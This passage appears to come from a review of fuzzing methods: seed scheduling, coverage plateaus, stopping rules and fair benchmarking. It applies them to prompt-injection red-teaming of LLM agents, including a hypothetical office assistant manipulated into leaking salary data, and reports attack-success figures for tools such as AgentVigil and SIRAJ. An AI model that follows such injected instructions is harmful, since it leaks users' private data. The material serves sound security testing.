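AFLFast and Entropic use only the results of past mutations. K-Scheduler, introduced in *Effective Seed Scheduling for Fuzzing with Graph Centrality Analysis* (She, Shah and Jana, 2022), also uses the program's control-flow graph, a map of which blocks of code can follow each other. It prioritises seeds whose paths run close to a lot of code that no input has reached.

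They remove the visited blocks from the graph and connect each seed to the unvisited blocks just beyond its path. Every node $i$ then gets a score called *Katz centrality*:

$$c_i = \alpha \sum_j A_{ij}\, c_j + \beta_i.$$

$A_{ij}$ is 1 if the graph has a link from $i$ to $j$, and 0 otherwise. The factor $\alpha$, which She and colleagues set to 0.5, makes distant blocks count for less. For a block at the edge of the explored code, $\beta_i$ is 1 minus the share of all mutations that reached the block's parent but not the block itself, so a block counts for less if many attempts have failed to reach it. For other nodes in their example, $\beta_i$ is 1.

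In that example, 70 of 100 mutations reached the branch before block A, and 30 reached the branch before block B. A leads to no other blocks, so its score is 0.3. B leads to two more unvisited blocks, so its score is $0.7 + 0.5 \times (1 + 1) = 1.7$. A seed next to A alone scores $1 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 1.15$, while a seed next to both scores $1 + 0.5 \times (0.3 + 1.7) = 2$, so it gets more energy.

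This idea is difficult to apply to the office assistant. The assistant can call any of its five tools after any other, so in a graph of those tools, every untried pair of calls would be one step from some seed, and there would be no remote regions to steer towards. The idea could be more useful for an agent whose software enforces an order, for example by requiring an approval before a payment.

### Treating the choice as a gamble

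T-Scheduler, introduced in *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (Luo, Herrera and colleagues, 2024), treats scheduling as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, where a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler has to try each machine enough to learn about it without spending too much on the bad ones. T-Scheduler uses a classic solution called *Thompson sampling*, in which the gambler draws a plausible value for each machine's odds and plays the machine with the highest draw.

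The machines here are features of the coverage map, such as branches, and the fuzzer keeps one favoured seed for each feature. For feature $k$, the scheduler draws

$$\theta_k \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_k, \beta_k),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is 1 plus the number of runs that covered the feature and discovered something new, and $\beta_k$ is 1 plus the number that covered it without a discovery. The full version, SAMPLE, multiplies this draw by another one that favours rarely covered features.

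Suppose eight runs of the office assistant went from reading a file to sending an email, and three of them discovered something new. The distribution for this feature is Beta(4, 6), which has a mean of 0.4. One other run went from reading a file to making a transfer, and it also discovered something new. The distribution for that feature is Beta(2, 1), which has a mean of 0.67 but a much wider spread. Without the rarity correction, the transfer feature has the higher draw about 82% of the time. The email feature has the higher draw the other 18% of the time, so the scheduler does not abandon it because of one transfer run.

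### How much better schedules perform

Most evidence from fuzzing shows small gains that shrink over time. She et al. ran K-Scheduler ten times on each of 12 programs, with the same underlying fuzzer as each rival schedule. Blackwell and Clark (2024), in *PrescientFuzz*, tested a related schedule on 23 programs. It also favours seeds near unexplored code, but gives less weight to code that many other seeds could reach.

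| Comparison | Early lead in coverage | Later lead |
|---|---|---|
| K-Scheduler over Entropic | 31.75% at 1 hour | 25.89% at 24 hours |
| K-Scheduler over AFLFast's schedule | 7.95% at 1 hour | 4.21% at 24 hours |
| K-Scheduler over AFL's default | 4.80% at 1 hour | 2.89% at 24 hours |
| PrescientFuzz over an AFLFast-based schedule | 1.6 points at 2 hours | 1.3 points at 23 hours |

The comparison with Entropic counts how often a run takes each branch as well as which branches it takes, so its percentages can't be compared with the others. She and colleagues explain that rival fuzzers eventually try the promising seeds too. On one font library, Entropic had overtaken K-Scheduler by 24 hours. K-Scheduler also had two processor cores, one of them for computing the schedule, while each rival had one. She and colleagues call AFLFast's schedule the next best of the AFL-based ones, but AFL's default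 came closer to K-Scheduler in their own averages.

Blackwell and Clark's most surprising result is that random choice beat the AFLFast-based schedule in the long run. They suspect that this schedule loses diversity because it mutates only a small set of favoured seeds. At the end, PrescientFuzz had higher median coverage than random choice on 12 of the 23 programs and lower median coverage on nine. On an image decoder, PrescientFuzz reached a coverage level within 15 minutes that took the other schedules over two hours, but random choice had almost caught up by the end.

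T-Scheduler's test was the largest, with 11 rival schedulers, 35 programs and over 35 CPU-years of fuzzing. To measure bug finding, Luo and colleagues ran each 72-hour campaign ten times. SAMPLE's campaigns found bugs 477 times in total, compared with 472 for FAST as implemented in AFL++, AFL's successor. SAMPLE found 65 distinct bugs, compared with 63 for FAST. These differences are tiny for a test this large, and COE, another of AFLFast's schedules, also found 65.

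Luo and colleagues also claim in their abstract to improve coverage over all 11 rivals, but their results contradict this. COE had the highest coverage, or tied for it, on 16 of 19 programs, compared with 13 for the best T-Scheduler variant, five for SAMPLE, and three for AFL-HIER, the fuzzer that groups its seeds. K-Scheduler did much worse on bugs than any AFL++ schedule, but it ran on the older AFL and could not run on two of the test libraries, so its schedule may not be the cause.

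### Whether a schedule changes which failures turn up

Like AFLFast, these schedules don't change the mutations, so in theory they only make discoveries happen sooner. Blackwell and Clark therefore expected PrescientFuzz to reach the same plateau sooner.

With a fixed budget, however, different schedules exposed somewhat different bugs. SAMPLE found 65 bugs, including nine that FAST missed. FAST found 63, so it must have found seven that SAMPLE missed. Some of this difference is chance. An average SAMPLE campaign exposed only 73% of the bugs that its ten campaigns exposed together, so two sets of ten campaigns with the same schedule would probably differ too. Luo and colleagues don't report a comparison of two such sets.

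The schedules plausibly explain some of the differences. Three of the bugs that FAST missed were memory errors in functions that it often ran, and Luo and colleagues attribute the misses to its penalty on common paths. K-Scheduler found a bug in an image library in 3.3 hours on average, while the T-Scheduler variants took 14 to 34 hours. The faulty function led to a lot of unexplored code, so K-Scheduler gave high priority to seeds that reached the function.

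FAST's weakness would matter for agents. Suppose the user asks the office assistant to answer a routine question from an outsider, and an injection gets the assistant to add a colleague's salary to the reply. The assistant makes the same calls as in dozens of harmless runs that look up a file and answer an email. A schedule that favours rare sequences of tools would give this seed very little energy, although one small change to it may produce a serious leak.

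### How agent testers divide their runs

AgentVigil, the black-box tool that served as the model for VeriGrey's baseline, has a more elaborate scheduler than that baseline. Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTVIGIL*, test each injection on a sample of tasks and score it by the share on which it succeeds, plus a bonus for tasks on which no earlier injection had succeeded. The tool then picks the seed with the highest value of

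$$\text{score}_i + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n_i + \varepsilon}},$$

where $n_i$ counts the variants descended from seed $i$, $N$ is the sum of these counts over all seeds, $C$ sets the weight of exploration and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The square root is large for neglected seeds and shrinks as the attacker works on them. Wang and colleagues describe the method as tree search because it records which injection came from which.

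On AgentDojo, AgentVigil ran for ten rounds, with three new injections per round. Handwritten attacks succeeded on 38% of tasks, AgentVigil's starting collection on 63%, and the full set after fuzzing on 71%. The starting collection accounts for 25 of the 33 points gained, and fuzzing for eight. On a set of web tasks, with ten new injections per round, the rates were 36%, 54% and 70%, so fuzzing contributed almost half of the gain. These rates appear to count a task as a success if any injection worked on it. If so, extra attempts alone would raise them.

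Wang and colleagues also tested random choice in place of both the scoring and the selection rule. Progress became markedly slower, but they show this only in a graph and don't report numbers or repeated runs. This is the closest thing in agent testing to an ablation of the scheduler alone. It suggests that informed choice works better than random choice, but it can't separate the effect of the bonus for new tasks from that of the exploration term.

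With so few rounds, the exploration term may not work as intended. If a new seed starts with a count of zero and $\varepsilon$ is tiny, its exploration bonus is enormous, and the tool will pick an untried seed before returning to one it has already mutated. Most of the tool's mutations use one parent and create one new seed, so it would rarely run out of untried seeds and would keep choosing the best of them. Wang and colleagues don't give the starting count, $C$ or $\varepsilon$, so it is unclear to what extent this happened.

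An *archive* avoids the competition between seeds by reserving a place for each kind of attack. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used this method, known as quality-diversity search, to test chat models. Its archive was a grid with one axis for the kind of harm and another for the style of attack, and each cell kept only its most effective prompt. T-MAP's archive of 64 cells applies the same idea to agents. But the grid preserves only the differences its designer chose. If the office assistant's grid had a single cell for leaks, an emailed salary file could replace a leak through a bank transfer.

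*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) instead gets its variety from the starting seeds. For each agent and risk category, a language model lists six specific harms, then writes five test cases for each harm, using the earlier cases to make the next one different. The attacker gets up to three attempts to make each case work, so no scheduler has to choose among the seeds.

The 30 test cases contained 28.4 distinct sequences of tool calls on average. This fell to 18.3 without access to the earlier cases, and to 15.6 when the list of harms was also removed. A model predicted these sequences from the test cases, rather than taking them from the agents' runs. Zhou and colleagues checked successful attacks on one agent and found that about 64% followed the predicted sequence in full.

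SIRAJ also provides cleaner evidence about diagnosis than most systems, because the versions it compares make the same number of attempts from the same seeds. One version of the attacker saw its earlier attempts and was told they had failed, while another also saw what the agent had done. With this added information, the success rate on cases the agent had initially refused rose from 37.8% to 45.6% on GPT-5-mini, from 47.3% to 52.2% on GPT-5 and from 49.6% to 55.8% on o4-mini.

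SIRAJ's approach is limited because the attacker must preserve each test case's original harm and sequence of tools. It would look for a leak through a bank transfer only if the first model had included one in a test case. A coverage-guided search could find such a transfer by chance and then build on it.

### Why small budgets could make scheduling more valuable

An agent campaign usually ends long before slower schedules can catch up, so a schedule's early lead could determine which failures the tester sees. Each wasted run also uses a larger share of the budget than it would in a longer campaign. A tester who spends 40 of 100 runs on seeds that the agent always refuses can't make up for them later in the campaign.

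Agent testers can also use much more sophisticated schedules. A fuzzer runs each input so quickly that lengthy analysis between runs slows it down a lot. On one database program, a competitor to T-Scheduler that used slow analysis ran only 58 inputs per second, against more than 450 for T-Scheduler, and found no bugs. An agent run can take minutes, so a tester could ask a language model to read every seed's trajectory and rank the seeds before each run, which would take a small fraction of the run's time.

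However, the evidence for an early lead comes from much longer campaigns. SAMPLE averaged about 94 inputs per second, or roughly eight million in 24 hours. At that rate, 100 runs take just over a second, and the one-hour mark at which K-Scheduler had its larger lead would come after more than 300,000 runs. These studies therefore provide almost no evidence about which schedule is best for the first 100 runs.

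### Why few runs give a scheduler little to learn from

Suppose each variant of one seed has a 30% chance of making progress and each variant of another has a 10% chance. After five variants of each, the better seed will be ahead 66% of the time, tied 24% of the time and behind 10% of the time. A tester who picks the leader, and tosses a coin if they are tied, will choose the better seed 78% of the time. For ten runs, that is a useful improvement on the 50% expected from guessing. But running five variants of each of 20 seeds would use the entire budget of 100 runs before the tester could act on the results.

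Random behaviour by the agent makes the problem worse. If 40 injections each have a 5% chance of producing an odd sequence of calls that the agent would rarely repeat, the chance of at least one such accident is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%. Schedules that reward rarity favour these runs. In the earlier example, FAST doubled the effort given to the bank transfer, up to the cap, after eight variants had failed to reproduce it. T-Scheduler's basic rule has the same weakness, because it lowers a feature's odds only after runs that cover the feature. If the transfer never happens again, its odds stay high. Entropic can also count noise as information, since an agent that reacts differently each time to the same injection produces varied results even if the mutations have no effect.

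A tester can check a rare seed by rerunning it before building on it. This takes a fuzzer almost no time, but rerunning each of ten seeds three times would use 30 of an agent tester's 100 runs. It makes sense to check only the seeds that are about to receive a lot of energy.

Scheduling also depends on variants resembling their parents. Luo and colleagues assume that inputs which led to discoveries are more likely to do so again. This is reasonable when a mutation changes a few bytes, as when "bad4u" keeps the first three letters of the word that causes the crash. But a language model can replace an injection's whole pretext and keep only its goal, and then the parent's record predicts little about the variant. In AFLFast's model, all schedules perform equally well if $p_{ij}$, the probability that mutating seed $i$ produces an input that takes path $j$, is the same for every seed $i$.

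How closely a variant resembles its parent probably depends on the mutation method. AgentVigil's instructions to shorten or rephrase an injection should preserve more of the parent than its instruction to write a similar one with different content. A tester could measure the resemblance from existing logs by checking whether variants of seeds that made progress got further than variants of seeds that did not. If the seed's progress made no difference, the tester could choose seeds at random and concentrate on improving the mutations.

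Choosing among broader groups is more promising for a small campaign. The office assistant's tester could divide the runs among five ways for data to leave the company, rather than among dozens of injections. Each group would get about 20 runs, and a difference between email and bank transfers is likely to persist even if the language model rewrites every injection from scratch. VeriGrey's energy rule may work partly by moving runs between goals in this way.

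Zhang and colleagues could test that explanation by keeping VeriGrey's mutations, tool-call records and rule for saving seeds, and comparing its energy rule with two alternatives. The first would choose randomly among all seeds. The second would divide the runs equally among the goals and then choose seeds at random. The test would be feasible, since each version would take at most 9,700 runs for one model across AgentDojo's 97 user tasks.

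## Deciding when to stop: coverage plateaus and what they hide

A better schedule can lead to earlier discoveries, but campaigns still tend to reach a *coverage plateau*, a stretch of testing in which new inputs add little or no coverage. The tester then has to decide whether to stop, carry on or change the search. A plateau may mean that no failures are left, that the remaining ones are rare, or that this search can't reach or detect them.

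### Why discovery slows

Suppose the office assistant can leak salaries in three ways, and a simple attacker has a fixed chance of triggering each one on every run. The chance is 20% for emailing the file, 2% for putting a salary in the reference line of a bank transfer, and 0.2% for adding a colleague's salary to a routine reply. If failure type $i$ has probability $p_i$ on each run, the chance that $n$ runs all miss it is $(1-p_i)^n$. The expected number of types found after $n$ runs is therefore

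$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1-p_i)^n\right].$$

| Runs | Emailed file | Bank transfer | Routine reply | Expected types found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 2% | 1.10 |
| 100 | about 100% | 87% | 18% | 2.05 |
| 1,000 | about 100% | about 100% | 86% | 2.86 |

The first ten runs find about one type of failure, the next 90 find about one more, and the next 900 find 0.8 of a type. Discovery slows because the attacker has already found the common failures, but the assistant is still just as vulnerable.

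After the first 100 runs, another 100 would find nothing new about 75% of the time. When that happens, there is still a 79% chance that the leak through a routine reply remains undiscovered, so a tester who doubled the number of runs and found nothing new would learn very little about that leak.

### The cost of the next bug

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) found the same pattern in more than four CPU-years of data from running AFL and libFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs. On one set of 25 programs, for example, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find the bugs that one machine found in almost six hours. But finding more bugs in the same time took exponentially more machines, so each additional bug might require doubling their number.

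Böhme and Falk simulated 512 machines by rescaling the times in their logs, as if one fuzzer had produced inputs 512 times as fast and every new seed had been available to all machines at once. Real machines would do worse. In a preliminary test, 32 grey-box fuzzers that didn't share their seeds gained little over 32 black-box fuzzers.

Their explanation is that a few bugs are very common and many are very rare, roughly following a power law. In a simulation with 1,000 bug types distributed this way, each doubling of the machines added about the same number of discoveries. This pattern would not hold if only one bug remained or if all bugs were equally likely.

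Coverage growth can also speed up again after a slow period. On Wireshark, a network analyser, AFL's coverage was no higher after the equivalent of 48 hours on one machine than after six. But on an XML library, coverage unexpectedly began to rise faster, and Böhme and Falk extended those campaigns to three months to examine the increase. A tester extrapolating from the early part of that curve would have underestimated later coverage.

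LoopTrap's success rate was 79% within five episodes and 86.3% by the sixteenth, which gives a partial curve for agents. If every target had been equally hard and the episodes independent, each episode would have had about a 27% chance of success, and the rate would have passed 99% by the sixteenth. Either some targets were much harder than others or the attacker had started to repeat itself, but the curve doesn't show which. It also counts successful attacks rather than kinds of failure, so a tester can get a more useful curve by plotting distinct failures against runs from a campaign's logs.

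### Bugs that appear after coverage flattens

Coverage can flatten well before bug discovery does. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, cite an experiment by Wei and colleagues in which more than half the bugs appeared in the last two thirds of the campaign, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%. A tester who stopped a third of the way through, when coverage had almost stopped growing, would have missed most of the bugs.

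Groce and Regehr, two software-testing researchers, describe four situations, depending on whether coverage and bug counts are still rising. If both are rising, the tester should continue. If both have stopped, the tester should change the fuzzer or the target. If coverage has stopped but new bugs keep appearing, the coverage measure is too crude to register the differences that matter. If coverage keeps rising but no new bugs appear, the fuzzer may be exploring irrelevant variation. They often encounter this last problem when they use AFL on compilers, where it seems to keep finding more ways for the parser to fail.

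Agent testers could easily face the first mismatch if their map records only tools, and the second if it records every search phrase.

### Estimating the chance of something new

A tester can estimate the chance that the next run will show new behaviour without knowing how many behaviours exist. The method, the *Good–Turing estimate*, dates from the Second World War, when, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts, Alan Turing and I. J. Good were breaking German naval ciphers. If $f_1$ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once in $n$ runs, the estimate is

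$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose 100 runs of the office assistant have produced twelve different sequences of tools, four of which appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next run produces a new sequence is 4/100, or 4%, so the tester can expect about one new sequence in the next 25 runs. If the tester picked one of the 100 runs at random and treated it as the next run, its sequence would be new only if no other run had produced it, which is true of four runs. The estimate is rough because the count could easily have been two or six by chance.

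Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, distinguish the chance of a new behaviour from the chance of a new bug, which should be smaller because most new behaviours are harmless. This makes the Good–Turing estimate a cautious upper limit on the risk, but only if every new bug also counts as new behaviour. For an agent, that depends on what the coverage map records. If the map records only tool-call sequences, and a leak in a routine reply adds no new tool calls, the chance of a new leak could be higher than the chance of a new sequence.

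The Good–Turing estimate can also be far too high when one run contains many new features. In an example by Lee and Böhme, one run enters a rarely visited part of a program and covers about a thousand new blocks of code. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme correct this by counting the runs that contain at least one feature seen only once. Three of the example's 100 runs do, so the corrected estimate is 3%.

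The correction made a large difference in black-box tests on eight programs. On the database SQLite, the chance of new coverage fell below one in a thousand after an average of 6.4 minutes of fuzzing. A tester relying on the corrected estimate would have stopped after 7.2 minutes, and one relying on Good–Turing after almost six hours. For the office assistant, the same problem arises if the map records pairs of calls, because a single long run can add several new pairs.

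### Why feedback makes the estimate unreliable

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the chance of each behaviour stays the same throughout the campaign, but coverage-guided search is useful because it changes those chances. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the resulting error *adaptive bias* and finds that estimators designed for black-box fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk that remains in a grey-box campaign. An engineer who trusts these estimators may stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

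For example, suppose the office assistant refuses 89 injections in the same way, and the ninetieth leads to a rejected bank transfer. One sequence has appeared once in 90 runs, so the estimate is 1.1%, which mostly reflects the 89 refusals. But the attacker will build its next injection on the one that led to the transfer, and that injection may have a 30% chance of producing something new.

Estimators designed for grey-box fuzzing are meant to account for this. One, the *mean local* estimator, keeps separate counts for each seed and weights them by how likely the fuzzer is to choose that seed next. Lee and Böhme found that it overestimated the chance of new coverage about 70-fold on average, or about 33-fold with their correction. Another existing estimator underestimated that chance by a factor of more than 2,000. Overestimates waste time, but underestimates are more dangerous because they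 make a target look safer than it is.

The mean local estimator also gives a high default value to seeds that the fuzzer has not yet mutated. In a 100-run agent campaign, many seeds would have few or no variants, so the result would depend heavily on these defaults.

Testers could reduce the bias by freezing the search near the end. They would stop adding seeds and updating the attacker, then do perhaps 30 runs, drawing seeds and changes from fixed distributions. Because the probability of each outcome would be constant across those runs, testers could use the Good–Turing method to estimate how often a run with the frozen attacker produces something that the other 29 don't. The estimate would not show what the attacker could find if it kept learning.

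### Rules for stopping

In practice, fuzzing teams usually stop when progress has stalled for a certain time. Lipp, Elsner and colleagues (2023), in *Green Fuzzing*, express this as a rule with a measure of progress $S$, a window $\delta$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The tester stops at time $t$ if

$$S(t) - S(t-\delta) \leq \epsilon.$$

The choice of measure can make a campaign stop too early or run too long. When Lipp and colleagues ran one fuzzer on a utility called size, it produced no crashes for almost 18 hours and then found several bugs. A rule based on crashes would have stopped the campaign too early, but function coverage was still rising, so a rule based on coverage would have kept it going. With a different fuzzer on the same program, coverage kept rising for about 11.5 hours after the last bug was found.

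Lipp and colleagues therefore proposed counting only functions that a machine-learning model rates as likely to contain vulnerabilities. They tested this on eight programs and eight fuzzers, in 1,280 campaigns of 24 hours, with windows of two to eight hours. Compared with ordinary function coverage, their rule missed at least one bug in only 5.7% of the campaigns that had found any. But it saved just 1.7 hours on average in the campaigns where it missed nothing, and 9.6 hours in those where it missed something, much of that by stopping too soon.

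For the office assistant, the equivalent would be to count new behaviour only when it involves the salary file or the banking tool. This could save many runs, but like a coverage map built on such categories, the measure could stay flat while an unexpected kind of leak was developing.

Another approach is to stop when discoveries become too rare to justify further testing. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, gives the example of stopping when a fuzzer covers fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. It also examines how well a tester can predict that rate.

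Ideally, testers would know how much coverage is possible. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reachable Coverage* that no method can determine this exactly for every program, so testers have to estimate it. Existing estimates tend to be too low in grey-box fuzzing. Some researchers have proposed waiting to estimate until the number of features seen once equals the number seen twice, when they expect adaptive bias to be small. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, registered a plan to test this rule on real programs and on artificial ones whose reachable coverage is known. Whatever they find, the rule looks unsuitable for short agent campaigns, where both counts are small and could be equal by chance.

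Small budgets make windows unreliable as well. If a behaviour has a 2% chance of appearing on each run, the chance of not seeing it in a window of $w$ runs is $0.98^w$, which is 67% for 20 runs and 36% for 50. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 150 runs, more than VeriGrey's budget for a campaign. With a budget of 100 runs, a quiet window can justify changing the search, but it is weak evidence that the target is safe.

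### Ways off a plateau

Changing the search can help far more than adding machines. Practitioners who discussed Böhme and Falk's results with them pointed out that how hard a bug is to find depends on the fuzzer, and that better mutations or feedback can make it orders of magnitude easier. Some bugs can't be found without such a change. Groce and Regehr give the example of Csmith, a program that generates C code to test compilers. It can't write code that compares strings, so it will never find a bug in how a compiler handles string comparisons.

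One option is to change the definition of coverage. If testers have kept full trajectories, they can apply the new definition to old runs without running the agent again. In the earlier example with six runs, relabelling the stored runs by the kind of data involved would put the rejected bank transfer back in the corpus.

New mutations and new seeds can also get a stalled fuzzer finding bugs again. Groce and Regehr tested a compiler for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Their fuzzer found a few bugs in early February and then nothing new for several days. On 21 February they added new mutations, and it began finding bugs again. It then found only a few more in over a month and more than a billion compilations. In May they expanded the starting seeds from one group of test files to all of them and found several new bugs, including some in a component the fuzzer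 had not previously tested. AFL's path coverage never levelled off in any of their runs, so a rule based on it would not have triggered these changes.

### Asking a language model for new inputs

ChatAFL, a fuzzer for network protocols, prompts a language model when coverage stops growing. It normally mutates sequences of messages to a server and counts how many sequences in a row have added no coverage. When the count reaches 512, which takes about ten minutes, it gives the model the conversation with the server so far and prompts it for a message that would move the server into a new state. In a preliminary test on a video-streaming protocol, 69% to 89% of the model's messages did this, depending on the starting state.

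ChatAFL also uses the model before the campaign to work out the message format and add missing message types to the seeds. With these two features alone, it covered 3.9% more branches than AFLNet, the fuzzer it is built on. Adding the model's help with plateaus raised the gain to 5.8%. These figures are averages over six programs, with ten 24-hour runs on each.

The difference in bugs was larger. ChatAFL found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, while AFLNet found three of those nine in the same time and no others. Triggering one of the nine requires a pause message, which was missing from the original seeds and which AFLNet never produced in any run. ChatAFL had the message from the start because the language model had added it to the seeds. In this case, the model helped the fuzzer reach the vulnerability by improving the seeds, rather than by helping it off a plateau.

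A model's suggestions depend on its knowledge of the target. *AFL-ICP* (2026) tested ChatAFL on industrial control protocols and found that it sometimes did worse than AFLNet, apparently because general language models have too little knowledge of these protocols. AFL-ICP works from the protocol's specification instead, and reached 53% more states than ChatAFL on average. *APFuzz* (2026) notes that using language models to extract message formats works for text-based protocols but not binary ones.

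Later tools differ in what the model produces. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes a service that monitors a fuzzer's seed folders and, when new seeds stop arriving, prompts a language model with information about the current coverage to generate new variations. In *LLM-Assisted Model-Based Fuzzing of Protocol Implementations* (2025), the model writes a program that generates random message sequences, then revises it based on the server's responses. In *Enhancing Protocol Fuzzing via LLM-Generated Semantic-Aware Mutators* (2026), the model writes the mutation methods. The fuzzer can reuse this generated code many times without calling the model again, which matters when it makes hundreds of runs per second.

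Agent testers gain less from that saving, since each run of the agent already uses a large model. They also can't escape a plateau by switching to a language model, because in most of their tools a language model already writes the attacks. They have to change that model's input or its task. For example, the tester could give it every route the office assistant has taken so far and ask for an attack that would lead to a different one.

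### Finding the cause of a plateau in agent testing

When coverage stalls in an agent campaign, the cause may be the feature map, a repetitive attacker or a robust target. Each calls for a different response, so it is worth using some of the remaining runs to identify the cause.

Coverage may plateau because the feature map is too coarse to show progress. To check, the tester can apply a finer map to the stored trajectories and see whether the runs since the plateau began contain anything new. Some apparent novelty will be noise, and the tester can measure how much by repeating one old input ten times. If 15 of the last 40 runs look new under the finer map, but so do four of the ten repeats, chance alone could explain the new-looking runs. If the repeats almost never look new, the original map was probably missing progress. Reading a few discarded runs in full is also worthwhile, because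 both maps may omit the same important detail.

Coverage can plateau because language models often return to the same ideas. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025) notes that repeated outputs reduce the variety of mutations and limit coverage. To check for this, the tester can group the latest injections by pretext, position and intended route for the data. If 35 of the last 40 claim to come from the finance director and ask for the file by email, the attacker is probably no longer producing new kinds of attack.

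A more direct test is to run a different attacker, with another model and new seeds, about 20 times on the same target and map. If new behaviour appears, the plateau was at least partly due to the original attacker. If none appears, the result is less conclusive, because an attacker with a 10% chance of finding something new on each run would still find nothing in 20 runs 12% of the time.

One way to make an attacker less repetitive is to show it its earlier test cases, as SIRAJ does. *FunFuzz* (Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos, 2026) instead runs several separate searches, each starting from a different topic, and occasionally moves the best inputs between them. On two C compilers, this covered more code and triggered more distinct failures than earlier fuzzers based on language models. An agent tester with only 100 runs could split them into perhaps four such searches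 of 25 runs each, which would leave each search few runs to build on what it finds.

Before concluding that the target is robust, the tester should check that the attacker's goal is possible in the test environment. MUZZLE does something similar by having the agent carry out the goal as an ordinary task. If the office assistant can't make a bank transfer even when its own user asks for one, the absence of leaks through transfers is not evidence that it resists attacks. AFL-ICP had the same problem with ordinary software. Its coverage of some libraries stalled because the test setup exposed only a few of their functions.

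The tester can then run the same campaign on a deliberately weakened copy of the agent, such as one without its injection filter or with a known vulnerability added. If the attacker finds nothing there either, the campaign is too weak to show that the real agent is robust. If the attacker succeeds against the copy but not the real agent, and other attackers also fail against the real agent, its defences are probably stopping the attacks.

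Even then, rare failures may remain. A failure with a 1% chance of occurring on each run has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 independent runs, but an outsider who sent the office assistant 500 similar emails would have a more than 99% chance of triggering it at least once.

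## Measuring whether one method beats another

Testers who change an attacker's feedback, schedule or mutations need to know whether the change helped. Fuzzing researchers compared their tools carelessly for years, and when they reviewed their evaluations, they found many of the comparisons unreliable. Agent testers can avoid those mistakes, but a fair comparison takes many runs.

### How fuzzing comparisons went wrong

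Klees and colleagues examined 32 fuzzing papers from 2012 to 2018 and found problems in every evaluation. Seventeen papers didn't mention how many campaigns they ran, which probably means one per fuzzer. Of the 15 that ran several, 12 gave no measure of how much the results varied.

Klees and colleagues ran the fuzzers AFL and AFLFast about 30 times each on five programs. On the utility nm, the median number of crashing inputs found was about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. But one AFL run found just over 1,200 and one AFLFast run found about 800, so a researcher who ran each fuzzer once could have wrongly concluded that AFL was better.

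The winner can also change during a campaign. When both fuzzers started from three sample files, AFLFast was ahead on nm after six hours, with a median of four crashes to AFL's none. After 24 hours, AFL was ahead, 14 to eight. Both differences were statistically significant.

Starting seeds mattered even more. The table gives the median number of crashes after 24 hours.

| Program and fuzzer | Starting from an empty file | Starting from one valid file |
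|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg, AFL with coverage switched off | 0 | 5,000 |
| FFmpeg, AFL | 382.5 | 102 |
| FFmpeg, AFLFast | 369.5 | 129 |
| nm, AFL | 448 | 23 |
| nm, AFLFast | 1,239 | 24 |

AFLFast's large lead on nm disappeared when the fuzzers started from a valid file. On FFmpeg, a video tool, whether coverage feedback appeared to help or hurt depended on the starting file. The figure of 5,000 is hard to interpret because AFL uses coverage to recognise repeated crashes and may not have been able to do so with coverage switched off. Still, anyone who tested only one starting file would have drawn a much too general conclusion.

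For an agent, the first set of injections is the equivalent of the starting file. If the injections are so weak that the office assistant always refuses, the attacker can learn little from its tool calls, and if they are so strong that most succeed at once, feedback can improve little on them.

### What a later review found

*SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 to see whether researchers had adopted better methods, and found that many had not. Of the papers, 63% used no statistical test, 55% used fewer than ten campaigns in at least one experiment, and half didn't identify the seeds they used.

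With too few campaigns, a statistical test cannot find a significant difference between two fuzzers. The usual choice, the *Mann–Whitney U test*, ranks both fuzzers' results together and checks whether one fuzzer's results tend to rank higher. If each fuzzer has three campaigns, the clearest possible outcome is that all three of one fuzzer's results beat all three of the other's. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them give this complete separation. Chance alone would therefore produce it 10% of the time, so the test can never reach the usual 5% threshold. A *permutation test*, which shuffles the results between the two groups, has the same limit with three campaigns each.

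Eight papers divided computing resources unequally. Four didn't count the new fuzzer's preparation time, such as time spent analysing the program, towards its budget. Another gave the new fuzzer twice as many processor cores as its rivals.

Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully support the papers' claims. They chose papers whose evaluations had attracted their attention, so these cases show how such problems arise but not how common they are.

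One of the eight introduced DARWIN, a fuzzer that learns which mutations to use. When Schloegel and colleagues replaced the learned choice with a random one, they found no significant difference in coverage. The original comparisons couldn't have isolated the effect of learning, because DARWIN differed from the other fuzzers in other ways too. Similarly, an agent tester who compares a feedback-guided attacker only with other people's attackers may credit the feedback with gains that come from other differences.

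FishFuzz's evaluation measured coverage in a way that favored FishFuzz. It ran every fuzzer's inputs on a copy of the program with FishFuzz's own instrumentation, which also counted branches in some added error-checking code. FishFuzz had kept inputs that reached those branches, while the other fuzzers had discarded them. On one program, FishFuzz had 8.44% more coverage than AFL++ with this instrumentation and 1.69% more with standard instrumentation.

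MemLock, which looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory, found many more "unique" crashes than AFL on three programs, but it found only three underlying bugs, while AFL found four.

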